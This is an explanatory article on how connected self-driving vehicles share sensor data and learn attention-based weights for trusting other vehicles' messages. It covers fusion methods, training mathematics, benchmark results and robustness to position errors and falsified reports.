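# How self-driving vehicles learn to weigh information shared by other vehicles

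## What vehicles share and what a trust weight does

In collaborative perception, road vehicles work together to detect objects. Each vehicle processes the readings of its own cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), sends part of the result to others by radio, and combines what it receives with its own view. Engineers call the radio link V2X, for "vehicle-to-everything", because the other end may be a car, a roadside unit or a cyclist's device. The vehicle that receives the messages and has to act on them is called the ego vehicle, and the vehicles and roadside units that send them are its collaborators. Some papers call the technique "cooperative" or "collective" perception.

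The ego vehicle cannot check a message against the collaborator's sensors, so it needs a rule for how much each message should count. Since about 2020, researchers have trained neural networks to provide that rule.

### Why a vehicle wants other vehicles' data

Two common reasons a vehicle's own sensors miss an object are that something solid blocks the view and that the object is so far away that too few laser pulses return from it. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) gives the example of a pedestrian at a signalised junction whom an approaching vehicle cannot see. A traffic camera has a clear view of the pedestrian, and a roadside computer helps to alert the vehicle. *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility* (Boban, Bazzi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an earlier comparison in which vehicles that shared their detections could perceive every object out to 250 metres,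 while vehicles that relied on their own sensors never perceived all of them. With sharing, it made little difference whether a vehicle had only a forward-facing sensor or an all-round set.

Some vehicles in Europe already broadcast their own position and speed. This helps only with road users that carry a radio, not with pedestrians, older cars or objects on the road such as a mattress, which is why Boban and colleagues think shared detections could be a game-changer. Standards bodies are also working on messages that carry a vehicle's planned trajectory, but these too cover only participating vehicles.

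### Three places to combine the data

In early fusion, vehicles exchange raw sensor data and run detection on the combined set. This preserves the most information and uses the most bandwidth. A single lidar frame takes about 4 megabytes, according to *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025), so a lidar that scans ten times a second would produce about 320 megabits per second. *SGCP* (2026), a proposal for organising collaborative perception, puts the demand at over 100 megabits per second per link. Boban and colleagues consider sending raw data over V2X networks practically infeasible.

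In late fusion, each vehicle detects objects by itself and sends only a list of them, typically as boxes with a class and a confidence value. *SGCP* gives a typical load of under 10 megabits per second, and the method works with any manufacturer's detector. However, it can lose useful evidence. Two vehicles may each receive a few faint lidar returns from the same distant car, too few for either to report it, even though the combined returns might have been enough.

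Intermediate fusion combines data between these two points. Each vehicle runs the first part of its neural network and sends the output, called a feature map. This is a grid of numbers, usually laid out as a bird's-eye view, that encodes what the vehicle senses at each place. *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025), a survey, describes this approach as the mainstream of the field, and most of the learned weighting methods belong here. *SimBEV2X* (2026), a dataset and data-generation tool, points out that the approach assumes all vehicles use identical feature-extracting networks. Features from different networks have different statistics, and accuracy drops sharply when a receiver mixes them. Manufacturers would therefore have to agree on one network for their vehicles to share features. Wang and colleagues note that this creates a security risk, because a shared network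 becomes widely known, including to people who want to attack it.

### One message, from sensor to detection

A collaborator that shares features uses a neural network to turn its lidar scan into a feature map. It attaches its position and heading, signs the message and transmits it. The ego vehicle checks the signature, then aligns the map by rotating and shifting the grid until both vehicles' maps describe the same patch of road in the same coordinates.

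Small heading errors and delays matter at this step. If the collaborator's heading estimate is off by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears almost 0.9 metres out of place. If the message arrives 100 milliseconds after the scan, a car travelling at 20 metres per second has already moved two metres. Wang and colleagues cite 100 milliseconds as the time budget for the whole chain.

Fusion comes next. In its simplest form the ego vehicle computes, for every cell *p* of the grid,

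F(p) = w₀(p)·X₀(p) + w₁(p)·X₁(p) + … + wₙ(p)·Xₙ(p)

Here X₀ is the ego vehicle's own feature map, X₁ to Xₙ are the aligned maps of its *n* collaborators, and the weights are non-negative and add up to one in each cell. The detection head, the last part of the network, turns the fused map F into boxes. Many networks compute the weights by attention, a learned scoring of each sender's features in each cell, and w is then called an attention weight. Because the weights add up to one, increasing one sender's weight leaves less for the others, including the ego vehicle's own sensor data.

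Late fusion works the same way, except that vehicles share a list of detected objects instead of a grid. The European standards body ETSI has defined a Collective Perception Message for this purpose. According to *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (2026), the message contains a reference time and position, a description of the sending station, and optional parts on its sensors and on regions where they perform differently from their nominal range, followed by the detected objects. Senders broadcast the message one to ten times a second, and receivers match the objects to their own by place, time and confidence, as *Frugal Collective Perception* (2026) explains. The trust weight applies when the receiver merges matched reports.

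### A hidden car, and a car that is not there

Suppose a parked lorry blocks the ego vehicle's view of a side road where a car is waiting. From its own sensors the ego vehicle gives the car a probability of 0.1. Vehicle A, which stands opposite the side road, gives it 0.9. Vehicle B gives it 0.1. The ego vehicle reports an object when the fused value exceeds 0.5. (Real networks weight features rather than finished probabilities, but the arithmetic works the same way.)

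With equal weights, the fused value is (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.37, and the ego vehicle misses the car. With weights of 0.2 for itself, 0.7 for A and 0.1 for B, the fused value is 0.02 + 0.63 + 0.01 = 0.66, and the ego vehicle detects it. Since the ego vehicle and B both report 0.1, the fused value is 0.1 plus 0.8 times A's weight. It passes 0.5, and the ego vehicle detects the car, only when A's weight is greater than the other two weights combined.

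Now suppose the side road is empty and A deliberately sends a false report. The lorry still blocks the ego vehicle's view, so its own estimate is still 0.1. B, which can see the road, reports 0.1, and A reports 0.9. The same weights give 0.66 again, and the ego vehicle brakes unnecessarily. A rule that takes only these three numbers as input must return the same answer in both cases, however long it is trained.

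A separate trust score could change the outcome. Suppose the ego vehicle multiplies each weight by an estimate of the sender's reliability, with 0.1 for A and 1 for the other two, and rescales the products to add up to one. A's weight falls from 0.7 to about 0.19, and the fused value falls to 0.25. The ego vehicle then no longer detects the phantom, but it would also miss a real car if A were honest.

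Telling the two cases apart requires information beyond the three numbers, such as whether B can see the road. A value of 0.1 may mean that B sees an empty road or that B cannot see the road at all, and only the first contradicts A. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a trust estimator that counts a missing report against an object only when the sender declares that it can see the location. The paper also allows for an attacker who falsifies that declaration.

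### Usefulness, quality and honesty

The example mixes three properties that a single weight can reflect, though a message can easily have one without the others. Usefulness is how much a message adds to what the ego vehicle already knows. A car directly behind the ego vehicle may send truthful, precise data that adds almost nothing about the road ahead. Quality is how closely the content matches the scene, given noise, delay and position error. A roadside unit might be the only observer of the hidden car but still place it two metres off. Honesty is whether the sender reports what it sensed, which even a sender with excellent sensors may not do.

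The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an association of vehicle manufacturers and suppliers, writes specifications for European V2X. Its *Features* (2025) defines the "value of information" as the information's estimated worth for road safety, and "confidence information" as the information's estimated accuracy. Under the specification, vehicles process perceived objects only when the objects meet set confidence requirements. However, the sender estimates the confidence of its own detections, so a faulty vehicle may overestimate it and a dishonest one can report any value.

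Low quality usually comes from a fault, or unintended error. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes how satellite positioning drifts by metres when buildings block or reflect the signal, and how busy radio channels add delays that vary from message to message. Detectors also make mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested a single-vehicle detector on simulated scenes and found that most wrong boxes were more than 50 metres from the vehicle and most errors were short-lived.

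Deliberate falsification takes two basic forms. Removal makes the receiver miss a real object, and spoofing makes it detect one that does not exist. Deliberate errors look different from accidental ones, at least when the attacker wants to cause a crash, because the target is near and the error has to last. Liu and colleagues cite a tracker running at 30 frames per second that drops an established object only after 60 consecutive misses, so an attacker would have to hide the object for two seconds. A defence can use this difference, but it is a tendency in simulated data, and an attacker who knows about it can adapt.

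Wang and colleagues divide attackers into outsiders and insiders. An outsider can jam the radio or interfere with satellite positioning. Jamming cuts the ego vehicle off from its collaborators but leaves its own sensors intact, so it sees less but nothing false. An insider attack comes from a participating vehicle with valid credentials, for instance one whose software has been compromised. Most research on trust weights concerns insiders, because cryptography does little against them.

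### What a signature proves

V2X messages carry digital signatures. *US: SAE Sensor Data Sharing*, a profile of the standards for exchanging sensor data in the United States and Canada, lists IEEE 1609.2 as the security layer. The sender signs each message with a private key and supplies a certificate from a recognised authority. The receiver uses the public key in the certificate to confirm that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since.

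All of this concerns what happens to a message after it is signed. In the threat model of Wang and colleagues, the attacker alters the data inside the compromised vehicle before the vehicle signs it with a genuine key, so the receiver's signature check correctly succeeds. A vehicle with a badly calibrated lidar also puts valid signatures on its mistakes. The receiver can use a signature to establish who is accountable for a message, but not whether there is a car in the side road.

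The consortium's specification requires vehicles to change the certificates they attach to messages, so a certificate does not identify a vehicle permanently. This complicates any scheme that builds a record of a sender over time.

The consortium handles the truth of a message's content separately, and less strictly. It requires vehicles to sign messages and to check the plausibility of their own data before sending ("shall"), but only recommends that they be able to check other vehicles' data and report discrepancies to a misbehaviour authority ("should"). The recommendation covers a vehicle's statements about its own position, speed and motion, but does not mention the objects it claims to have seen.

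### How researchers test the weights

Most experiments use one of a few public datasets. OPV2V, V2X-Sim and V2XSet were generated with the CARLA driving simulator. OPV2V contains only vehicles, while the other two add roadside units. V2V4Real and V2X-Real were recorded on real roads, the first with two instrumented cars and the second with cars and roadside sensors. Simulation supplies exact positions and a complete list of the objects present, which makes errors easy to count but also makes methods that depend on good alignment look better than they would on real roads. With both kinds of data, researchers normally add the attacks themselves by altering the shared messages, so a detection rate measures performance only against the attacks they chose to program. A recording also cannot show how traffic would have reacted if the ego vehicle had braked.

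Average precision (AP) measures how well a system detects objects. A detected box counts as correct if its overlap with a real object's box is at least a set fraction, often 0.5 or 0.7, of the total area the two boxes cover. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. AP combines the two across all confidence thresholds into a score from 0 to 1. It suits general comparisons but barely reflects the effect of a targeted attack. If an attacker hides one of a thousand cars in a test set, recall falls by a tenth of a percentage point, even if that car was about to cross the ego vehicle's path.

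The usual measures of how well a system spots bad senders are its true-positive and false-positive rates. Liu and colleagues flag a vehicle when its trust falls below a threshold η, so the true-positive rate is the probability that an attacker's trust is below η, and the false-positive rate is the same probability for an honest vehicle. The chance of wrongly flagging at least one vehicle grows with the number of honest collaborators. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, an ego vehicle with four honest collaborators would wrongly flag at least one of them in about 19 per cent of assessments, if the errors are independent.

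ROC-AUC summarises both rates over all thresholds. It equals the chance that the method ranks a random attacker as more suspicious than a random honest vehicle, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A vehicle on the road must use one threshold, and a high ROC-AUC does not guarantee a tolerable false-alarm rate at that threshold.

### What is on the road

Böhm (2025), in *9 years of C-ITS operations in Europe*, counted 2.5 million radio-equipped vehicles and about 3,000 roadside units across 21 countries. Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* reports that the brand has produced more than two million equipped vehicles, so Volkswagen probably accounts for most of the fleet. These cars exchange warnings and location data. *CAMASA* (2026), a dataset recorded from production vehicles, mostly Volkswagens, contains two types of message: periodic updates on a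 vehicle's own state and hazard warnings triggered by events.

By comparison, vehicles have barely begun to share the objects they detect. The CAR 2 CAR specification describes this kind of sharing, but manufacturers may implement a subset of the features, and the first vehicle profile for this generation of services was published only in December 2025, according to the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Release Overview* (2025). *Cooperative Robotics Reinforced by Collective Perception for Traffic Moderation* (2026) describes a research trial with the usual division, in which the Volkswagen sent its own status and the object messages came from the project's infrastructure sensors. In October 2026, Boban and colleagues wrote that V2X deployments were still limited and that attention had so far gone mainly to own-status messages.

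The United States is at a similar or earlier stage. SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (J3224, 2022) defines an object-sharing message for vehicles and roadside units. GlobalAutoRegs' *SAE VRU Standards Development* gives August 2026 as the expected publication date for a companion document on roadside detection of pedestrians and cyclists. When the US Department of Transportation's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* was published, the department was still reviewing proposals for prototype intersection safety systems, with up to $17 million available.

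None of these accounts describes a production vehicle that shares neural-network features. The ETSI and SAE messages carry detected objects, and the requirement for identical networks makes feature sharing difficult in a mixed fleet. Most learned trust weights are applied to shared features, and this kind of sharing still appears to be limited to simulation, recorded data and research prototypes.

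## 2018–2022: weights learned from the task alone

Learned message weights came to driving research from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several software agents learn by trial and error to earn a reward. No agent sees the whole scene, so each sends the others a list of numbers, and training determines what the numbers mean. CommNet, a 2016 design, averaged all incoming messages, so an irrelevant message had as much influence as a vital one. Attention replaced the average with weights that depend on both the sender and the receiver.

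From 2020, researchers used the same mechanism to combine observations from drones and vehicles. The networks learned the weights entirely from training on a task, such as avoiding collisions, labelling images or detecting cars, without any labels for reliability.

### Attention between simulated cars

In *TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018), each agent broadcasts a message in two parts. A signature of 16 numbers indicates which kind of receiver the message concerns, and a value of 32 numbers carries the content. The receiver computes a query, also 16 numbers, from its memory of what it has observed and received. It scores each message by taking the dot product of the query and the signature (multiplying matching entries and adding the results), and a high score gives the message a large weight. Each agent also scores its own message, so it can rely on itself when it needs no help.

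During training, a central critic network estimated the future reward of the agents' joint actions, and each agent's policy shifted towards actions with higher estimates. Because every step from signature to action is differentiable, this adjustment also changed the signatures and queries. At test time, the agents acted without the critic, using only their own observations and the messages.

One test was a simple traffic simulation in which cars follow fixed routes across a grid, see only the three-by-three block of squares around them, and choose at each step whether to accelerate or brake. Each collision carries a 10-point penalty, and a small time penalty discourages waiting. In the hard version, with four connected junctions and up to 20 cars, the success rate was 74.1 per cent without communication, 78.9 per cent with CommNet and 84.6 per cent with TarMAC, rising to 97.1 per cent when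 the cars exchanged two rounds of messages before each action. The cars learned from the reward alone to give the most attention to cars between two junctions.

Another experiment gives a better idea of what the weights measure. Four agents searched a large image for coloured shapes. When all four were looking for red, attention and plain averaging both succeeded 89.5 per cent of the time. When the agents had different targets, attention succeeded 85.8 per cent of the time and averaging 82.4 per cent, but that gap is about the size of the statistical error. If attention did help, it was because some messages mattered more to one receiver than to another.

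This kind of attention never gives a message a weight of exactly zero. Das and colleagues saw this as a problem in competitive games, because some of the sender's private information always leaks to opponents. They therefore added a gate from an earlier system, IC3Net, that lets each agent decide at every step whether to send anything. In a predator-and-prey game with ten agents, adding attention to the gate cut the average length of a game from 52.4 steps to 41.7.

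Other designs put the gate at the receiving end, where it still selects messages for relevance. *Learning Multi-Agent Coordination through Connectivity-driven Communication* (2020) describes one in which a recurrent network controls which incoming messages reach the part that selects actions. According to *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), G2ANet uses a yes-or-no gate to remove irrelevant messages, then weights the rest with attention.

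### The softmax formula

In the feature-sharing systems that followed, the network can run the same calculation separately in every cell of the grid. Take one cell, and let x₀ be the ego vehicle's feature vector there and x₁ to xₙ the aligned vectors of its collaborators. One learned matrix turns x₀ into a query q, and another turns each sender's vector xⱼ into a key kⱼ, which plays the part of TarMAC's signature. Then

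sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₀) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

x̃ = α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ

Here d is the length of the key, and dividing by its square root stops scores from growing merely because the vectors are long. The second line is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The fused feature x̃ is one cell of the fused map, and αⱼ is the attention weight. (Many networks also multiply each xⱼ by a third learned matrix before the sum, which does not affect the argument below.)

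In the earlier example of the car hidden behind a lorry, scores of 0 for the ego vehicle, 1.25 for vehicle A and −0.69 for vehicle B produce the weights 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 after rounding. Only the differences between scores affect the weights, so a softmax cannot indicate that every message is poor. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that TarMAC performed badly or failed to train in some experiments, and replaces the softmax with a separate sigmoid function for each message. Each weight then lies between 0 and 1 regardless of the others, so all can be low at once.

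### How training moves a score

Training compares the network's output with the correct answer and computes a loss L, a number that grows with the error. It then changes the network in whatever direction reduces L. To see what this does to the weights, consider a small increase in the score sⱼ. The sender's own weight rises and all the others fall:

∂αⱼ/∂sⱼ = αⱼ(1 − αⱼ), and ∂αₖ/∂sⱼ = −αⱼαₖ for every other sender k

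Multiplying each of these changes by the matching feature vector and adding them up gives the change in the fused feature:

∂x̃/∂sⱼ = αⱼxⱼ − αⱼ(α₀x₀ + … + αₙxₙ) = αⱼ(xⱼ − x̃)

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score is therefore

∂L/∂sⱼ = αⱼ (∂L/∂x̃) · (xⱼ − x̃)

The difference xⱼ − x̃ points from the fused feature towards the sender's message, and ∂L/∂x̃ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If moving the fused feature towards the message would lower the training loss, the dot product is negative and training raises the sender's score, and with it the sender's weight; if the move would raise the loss, training lowers both. The expression has no term for whether the sender reported what it sensed.

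In the lorry example, suppose the features are the three probabilities (0.9 from A and 0.1 from each of the others) and training starts with equal weights, which give a fused value of about 0.37. Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the truth. If the car is there, the gradient is about −0.48 for A and +0.24 for each of the others, so training raises A's score. If A's report is false and the road is empty, the gradient for A is about +0.28, so training lowers its score.

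The second case rarely arises when all the senders in the training data are honest. A confident report of a hidden car then nearly always matches a real car, so the network learns to give such reports a large weight. A few dishonest senders would not change that weight much. If 5 per cent of A's reports in this situation were false and nothing in the features distinguished them, the fused value with the lowest average loss would be 0.95. That is higher than A's own 0.9, so training would keep moving weight towards A. The network can learn about honesty from false messages only if they differ from true ones in a way it can detect.

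The formula also shows that when a message equals the fused feature, xⱼ − x̃ is zero and the sender's score does not change, even if the sender is perfectly accurate. The score hardly changes when the sender's weight is very small, because αⱼ multiplies the whole gradient.

Training adjusts the matrices that produce queries and keys, and the network computes new scores from the features each time, so it doesn't store a score for a particular vehicle. In the example, training raises the score of any message that resembles A's, whichever vehicle sent it. On the road, the ego vehicle has no correct answers and therefore no loss to learn from, so its weights depend on what was useful in training.

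### When2com: one weight for each sender

*When2com* (Liu, Tian et al., 2020) applied attention to collaborative perception, mainly to save bandwidth. In its experiments, five or six simulated drones flew over a city, and each drone's network labelled every pixel of its camera image by type of object. Each drone computes a short query and a longer key from its image, but broadcasts only the query. The others compare it with their own keys to estimate how much their views could help. Drones send their feature maps, which are much larger, only over the links kept after this comparison. A drone also compares its query with its own key, and a high score means it does not need help.

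In operation, the network deletes every weight below 1/N, where N is the number of drones (0.2 for five drones). The receiver's own features enter the final stage both separately and through the weighted sum, so a low score for its own view cannot erase it. A more serious limitation is that each sender has a single weight for its entire feature map, so a view that is sharp on one side and blocked on the other gets the same weight on both sides.

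The network's only supervision was the correct pixel labels, yet it learned to avoid bad images. In one experiment, Liu, Tian and colleagues added noise to the images of several drones and gave a clean copy of each spoiled image to another drone. They scored each method by the average overlap between predicted and true regions, where 100 is perfect. Drones with spoiled images scored 30.1 on their own and 23.7 with CommNet, which averages good and bad views together. TarMAC reached 51.1 and When2com 56.5, close to the 57.9 that the drones scored with clean images. When2com also sent less data than TarMAC, at 0.385 megabytes per frame compared with 2.5.

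So attention trained only on the task can learn to ignore damaged input, as long as the damage appears in training and reduces accuracy there. The clean copies made this unusually easy. In a harder test, where other drones' views only partly overlapped with the damaged one, When2com scored 30.4, compared with 25.2 without communication and 47.9 with clean images.

### OPV2V: a weight for each location

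Vehicles at a junction usually see different parts of it well, so a single weight per vehicle wastes information. *OPV2V* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) applies attention separately to each cell of the feature map. Each nearby vehicle converts its lidar points to the ego vehicle's coordinates, extracts a feature map, then compresses and sends it. The ego vehicle decompresses the maps and uses attention to combine the feature vectors that describe the same place. The network can then give more weight to one car's features on the left side of the junction and to another's on the right.

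The dataset that accompanied this method has 73 simulated scenes, with an average of about three connected vehicles per frame. With PointPillars, a widely used lidar detector, AP at 0.7 overlap was 0.602 for the ego vehicle alone, 0.781 with late fusion, 0.800 with early fusion and 0.815 with attentive fusion. All the scores were lower, but in the same order, in scenes modelled on Culver City in Los Angeles, which the training data did not include (0.471, 0.668, 0.696 and 0.735).

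Attentive fusion beat early fusion, which is surprising because early fusion starts from complete sensor data. Xu and colleagues credit the attention layer, but their benchmark doesn't include intermediate fusion without attention, so it cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of sharing features. In another test, where every added vehicle shared honest data, AP rose with the number of vehicles, up to seven, with smaller gains after the fourth.

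### Where2comm: the sender's confidence enters the weight

*Where2comm* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) added a confidence score that the sender computes for its own data. Each vehicle runs a detector on its own feature map to produce a confidence map C, which gives every cell a value between 0 and 1. The value is high where the detector finds a likely object. The vehicle also computes a request map, R = 1 − C, which is high where the detector has found nothing and may have missed an object.

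In the first round, vehicles broadcast the features of their most confident cells along with their request maps. In later rounds, each sender multiplies its confidence in each cell by the receiver's request for it and sends the cells with the highest products, as many as the bandwidth allows. In the lorry example, the ego vehicle's confidence at the side road is 0.1, so its request is 0.9. Vehicle A's confidence there is 0.9, so the product is 0.81 and A sends the cell. For a car that both vehicles can see clearly, the product is 0.09, so A does not send that cell.

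The receiver then computes attention weights in each cell and multiplies them by the sender's confidence:

weight of sender j = (attention weight of j) × Cⱼ

If two senders each receive an attention of 0.4, one that reports a confidence of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.36, and one that reports 0.2 gets 0.08. Because attention is multiplied by confidence, the weights may not add up to one. Hu and colleagues trained the whole system with a detection loss, and the confidence map shares its parameters with the detector, so again there was no separate training target for reliability.

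On DAIR-V2X, recorded on real roads with one vehicle and one roadside unit, Where2comm raised AP at 0.5 overlap from 0.500 without collaboration to 0.637, while the best earlier method reached 0.560. It could also match earlier systems on that dataset while sending about a hundredth as much data. Adding the confidence factor to the fusion step raised AP from 0.398 to 0.473 on OPV2V with cameras, but left it at 0.591 on the lidar data of V2X-Sim.

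This design creates two problems for trust. The first is that the sender computes a number that increases its own influence, as with the confidence values in European object messages. The receiver recovers C from the request map in the message and cannot measure it independently.

The other concerns empty space. If vehicle B has a clear view of an empty side road, its confidence there is low because there is no object to detect. Multiplying that confidence by the ego vehicle's request gives 0.09, so B will probably not send the cell, and if it does, the cell will get little weight. The ego vehicle therefore tends to lose evidence that could expose a phantom car. *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that sending fewer cells also leaves the receiver with less overlapping data for cross-checks, and that an attacker can exploit the preference for high-confidence cells.

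### Coopernaut: from shared data to steering

All the road-vehicle systems above produce detections. *COOPERNAUT* (Cui, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) instead trained a network to turn shared lidar data directly into throttle, brake and steering commands. Each neighbouring car reduces its scan of about 65,000 points to 128 key points, and sends each key point's position with 128 numbers describing the area around it. At ten scans a second this takes about 5.1 megabits per second, within the 7.2 that the team measured with real V2X radios on moving vehicles.

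The ego vehicle does not weight its collaborators. If more than three cars send messages, it chooses three at random. It converts their key points to its own coordinates and merges points that fall close together by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value for each feature. A single message with large values can therefore replace what the others sent about the same place. An attention layer then combines nearby points without regard to which car sent them.

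The network learned by imitating an expert program that was given the complete lidar scans of all neighbouring vehicles and the positions and speeds of other road users. In the first stage, behaviour cloning, training minimised the difference between the network's commands and the expert's. The training data for this stage covers only situations that the expert gets into, and a small mistake can take the learner outside them. The second stage therefore used DAgger, a method that lets the learner drive part of the time, records what the expert would have done in the resulting situations, and adds these examples to the training data. The error in the commands also trained the message encoder, so the cars learned to share information that helped with driving.

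Cui and colleagues tested the policy in closed loop, meaning its commands moved the simulated car and changed what happened next. In each of three scenarios, a large vehicle or a queue hid a car on a collision course. The table gives averages over three runs, each with 27 versions of the scenario. Success means reaching the destination in time without a collision.

| Method | Overtaking: success / collision (%) | Left turn: success / collision (%) | Red-light violation: success / collision (%) |
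|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 45.3 / 35.8 | 40.3 / 55.6 | 47.3 / 51.4 |
| Raw lidar points | 81.9 / 11.9 | 72.8 / 26.3 | 78.6 / 17.7 |
| Shared grid features | 70.0 / 16.1 | 53.5 / 33.3 | 64.2 / 35.0 |
| Coopernaut | 90.5 / 4.5 | 80.7 / 18.1 | 80.7 / 17.7 |

Sharing roughly doubled the success rate, but the car still crashed in more than one in six of the left-turn and red-light tests. The expert drove at a target speed of only 20 kilometres per hour, every collaborator was honest, and the simulation left out transmission delay. Even so, the results showed that shared features could prevent simulated crashes as well as improve detection scores. They are now mainly of historical interest, and *CooperDrive* (2026) is a recent example of work on the same problem.

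### Early beliefs about robustness

Xu and colleagues justified their design, attentive fusion, by arguing that robust detection needs a method that can "pay attention to important observations while ignoring disrupted ones". Their experiments varied the number of vehicles and the amount of compression but did not include disrupted observations, so they did not test whether attentive fusion could ignore them.

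Hu and colleagues added random position errors with a standard deviation of up to 0.6 metres, and Where2comm still outperformed a single agent without collaboration. On their drone dataset, two earlier systems did worse than the single agent once the errors passed 0.4 and 0.5 metres respectively. They say that attention helped by selecting suitable features and the confidence map by filtering out noisy ones. However, they compared complete systems, so the results do not show how much either part contributed. Random position errors are also a mild test of trust, since they do not favour any particular false result.

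Coopernaut's simulation included packet loss of up to 5 per cent and slight errors in vehicle position, but Cui and colleagues otherwise assumed accurate localisation. The perception and driving papers covered only these faults and the noisy images in When2com. None included a collaborator that deliberately sent false data.

*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) had already given reason to test for this in January 2021, eight months before OPV2V appeared. It showed that a single manipulated feature message, indistinguishable from a normal one, could severely degrade a receiver's performance. The attack weakened as the number of honest senders grew, which gave some hope that adding collaborators would dilute a manipulated message. But dilution depends on the attacker's share of the total weight, and in attentive fusion the message's content helps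 determine that share. Wang and colleagues later exploited this weakness with attacks that capture the attention weights.

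## 2020–2026: training on noisy, delayed and falsified messages

The training data for the attention networks of 2020 to 2022 contained few bad messages. One remedy is to add more. Researchers have tried adding position errors, small changes computed to cause as many mistakes as possible, and examples labelled honest or malicious. A related approach leaves the messages unchanged and trains the network to predict how well each sender could see.

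What the network learns depends on how its training messages are labelled. If the labels mark messages that are half a metre out of place, the network learns to detect misplaced messages. It may or may not also detect deliberately falsified ones.

### Position errors with labels

*Learning to Communicate and Correct Pose Errors* (Vadivelu, Ren and colleagues, 2020) started from V2VNet, a network in which vehicles share feature maps to detect other road users and forecast their movement. V2VNet averages incoming messages, so each counts equally. Its average precision at 0.7 overlap fell from 0.90 with exact positions to 0.35 with random errors in each vehicle's position and heading (standard deviations of 0.4 metres and 4 degrees).

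The team added three parts before the fusion step. A regression network compares the ego vehicle's feature map with each aligned message and estimates how far to shift and rotate the message to make the two match. A consistency step then searches for a set of vehicle positions that fits these pairwise estimates, and reduces the influence of estimates that differ greatly from the rest. Finally, an attention layer weights the corrected messages, since some will still be out of place.

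The attention layer reads the ego vehicle's map and message *j* together and produces a score sⱼ between 0 and 1. The weight is

aⱼ = sⱼ / (α + s₁ + … + sₙ)

where α is a learned number that, unlike a softmax, lets all the weights be low at once. Suppose α is 0.5 and the ego vehicle receives two messages that both score 0.1. Each gets a weight of about 0.14, whereas without α each would get 0.5. If both score 0.9, each gets about 0.39.

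To train the scores, Vadivelu and colleagues gave half the vehicles in each scene large errors (0.4 metres and 4 degrees) and the other half tiny ones (1 centimetre and 0.1 degrees). A message's label was 0.9 if both sender and receiver had tiny errors, and 0.1 otherwise. The loss was

L = 0.9 × (detection and forecasting loss) + 0.1 × (average cross-entropy between labels and scores)

Cross-entropy is a standard penalty for predicted probabilities that differ from their labels. The model was much less effective when trained on the task loss alone, without the second term. This is evidence against the approach of the earlier attention networks, which relied on the task loss to teach reliability.

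The label applies to a pair of vehicles rather than to the sender alone. If the ego vehicle's position is wrong, even a perfect collaborator's message is labeled 0.1. This is reasonable for fusion because the two maps do not line up, but a low score does not show which vehicle caused the mismatch.

The table shows AP at 0.7 overlap for different combinations of the three parts. The last column doubles the errors used in training.

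| Parts added to V2VNet | No error | 0.4 m, 4° | 0.8 m, 8° |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.901 | 0.350 | 0.371 |
| Attention | 0.904 | 0.677 | 0.676 |
| Regression | 0.878 | 0.772 | 0.603 |
| Regression and consistency | 0.889 | 0.822 | 0.610 |
| All three | 0.899 | 0.864 | 0.763 |

Correcting the messages worked better than down-weighting them at the error level used in training, but worse at twice that level. This was probably because the regression network made more bad corrections at the higher level, while the attention layer could still give the resulting messages less weight. Using the full system barely reduced performance on clean data.

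Simply training V2VNet on noisy positions, without labels or extra parts, also made it more robust, but reduced accuracy when positions were good. Vadivelu and colleagues explain that the original network gave messages too much weight and the retrained one gave them too little. A score for each message lets the network discount the bad ones without discounting all of them.

They also tested a constant offset, as a miscalibrated vehicle might have, instead of random scatter around the true position. This kind of error was absent from training, but the system still performed much better than a vehicle without collaborators. The test errors were large by real-world standards, since the team puts 99 per cent of map-based localisation errors well below 0.2 metres. However, the lidar data were simulated from scenes reconstructed from real recordings, and position error was the only fault.

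Later systems dealt with misplaced and late messages in other ways. *A Survey on Intermediate Fusion Methods for Collaborative Perception* (2024) lists two mechanisms in V2X-ViT, a 2022 network: attention over windows of several sizes, and a correction for space and time. Window attention lets a cell draw on its neighbours, so a feature placed a cell or two off can still contribute. The same survey describes CoAlign, which adjusts the estimated positions of vehicles and detected objects together and does not need accurate positions in training. Both systems can correct or tolerate errors in messages without assessing the sender.

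A model that tolerates misalignment can still perform worse with shared data than a vehicle working alone. *UECP* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) compared V2X-ViT with a vehicle working alone on two datasets recorded on real roads, without adding any errors. V2X-ViT raised average precision at 0.5 overlap from 0.542 to 0.725 on DAIR-V2X but lowered it from 0.440 to 0.372 on V2V4Real.

### Predicting how well a sender can see

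In Where2comm, a message's weight depends partly on the confidence of the sender's own detector. Yang and colleagues argue that this confidence is weak evidence, because it comes from the same detector that makes the mistakes. If the detector reports a car where there is none, its confidence at that location is high, so the message gets more weight there and the false car is more likely to remain after fusion. Fusion can also miss a real car, because low confidence can make it discard faint evidence that several vehicles share, much as late fusion does.

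Yang and colleagues instead base uncertainty on a physical measurement, the density of lidar points. Glass, distance and obstructions all reduce the number of laser points that come back, so density roughly indicates how well a vehicle could sense a place. To make the training label, they divide the ground into cells 0.4 metres wide, count the points in each, rescale the counts to between 0 and 1, and subtract the result from 1, so cells with few points have high uncertainty. A small branch of the network learns to predict this map, called U, from the vehicle's features. Its loss grows with the cube of the error, so large errors dominate, and a second term keeps edges sharp.

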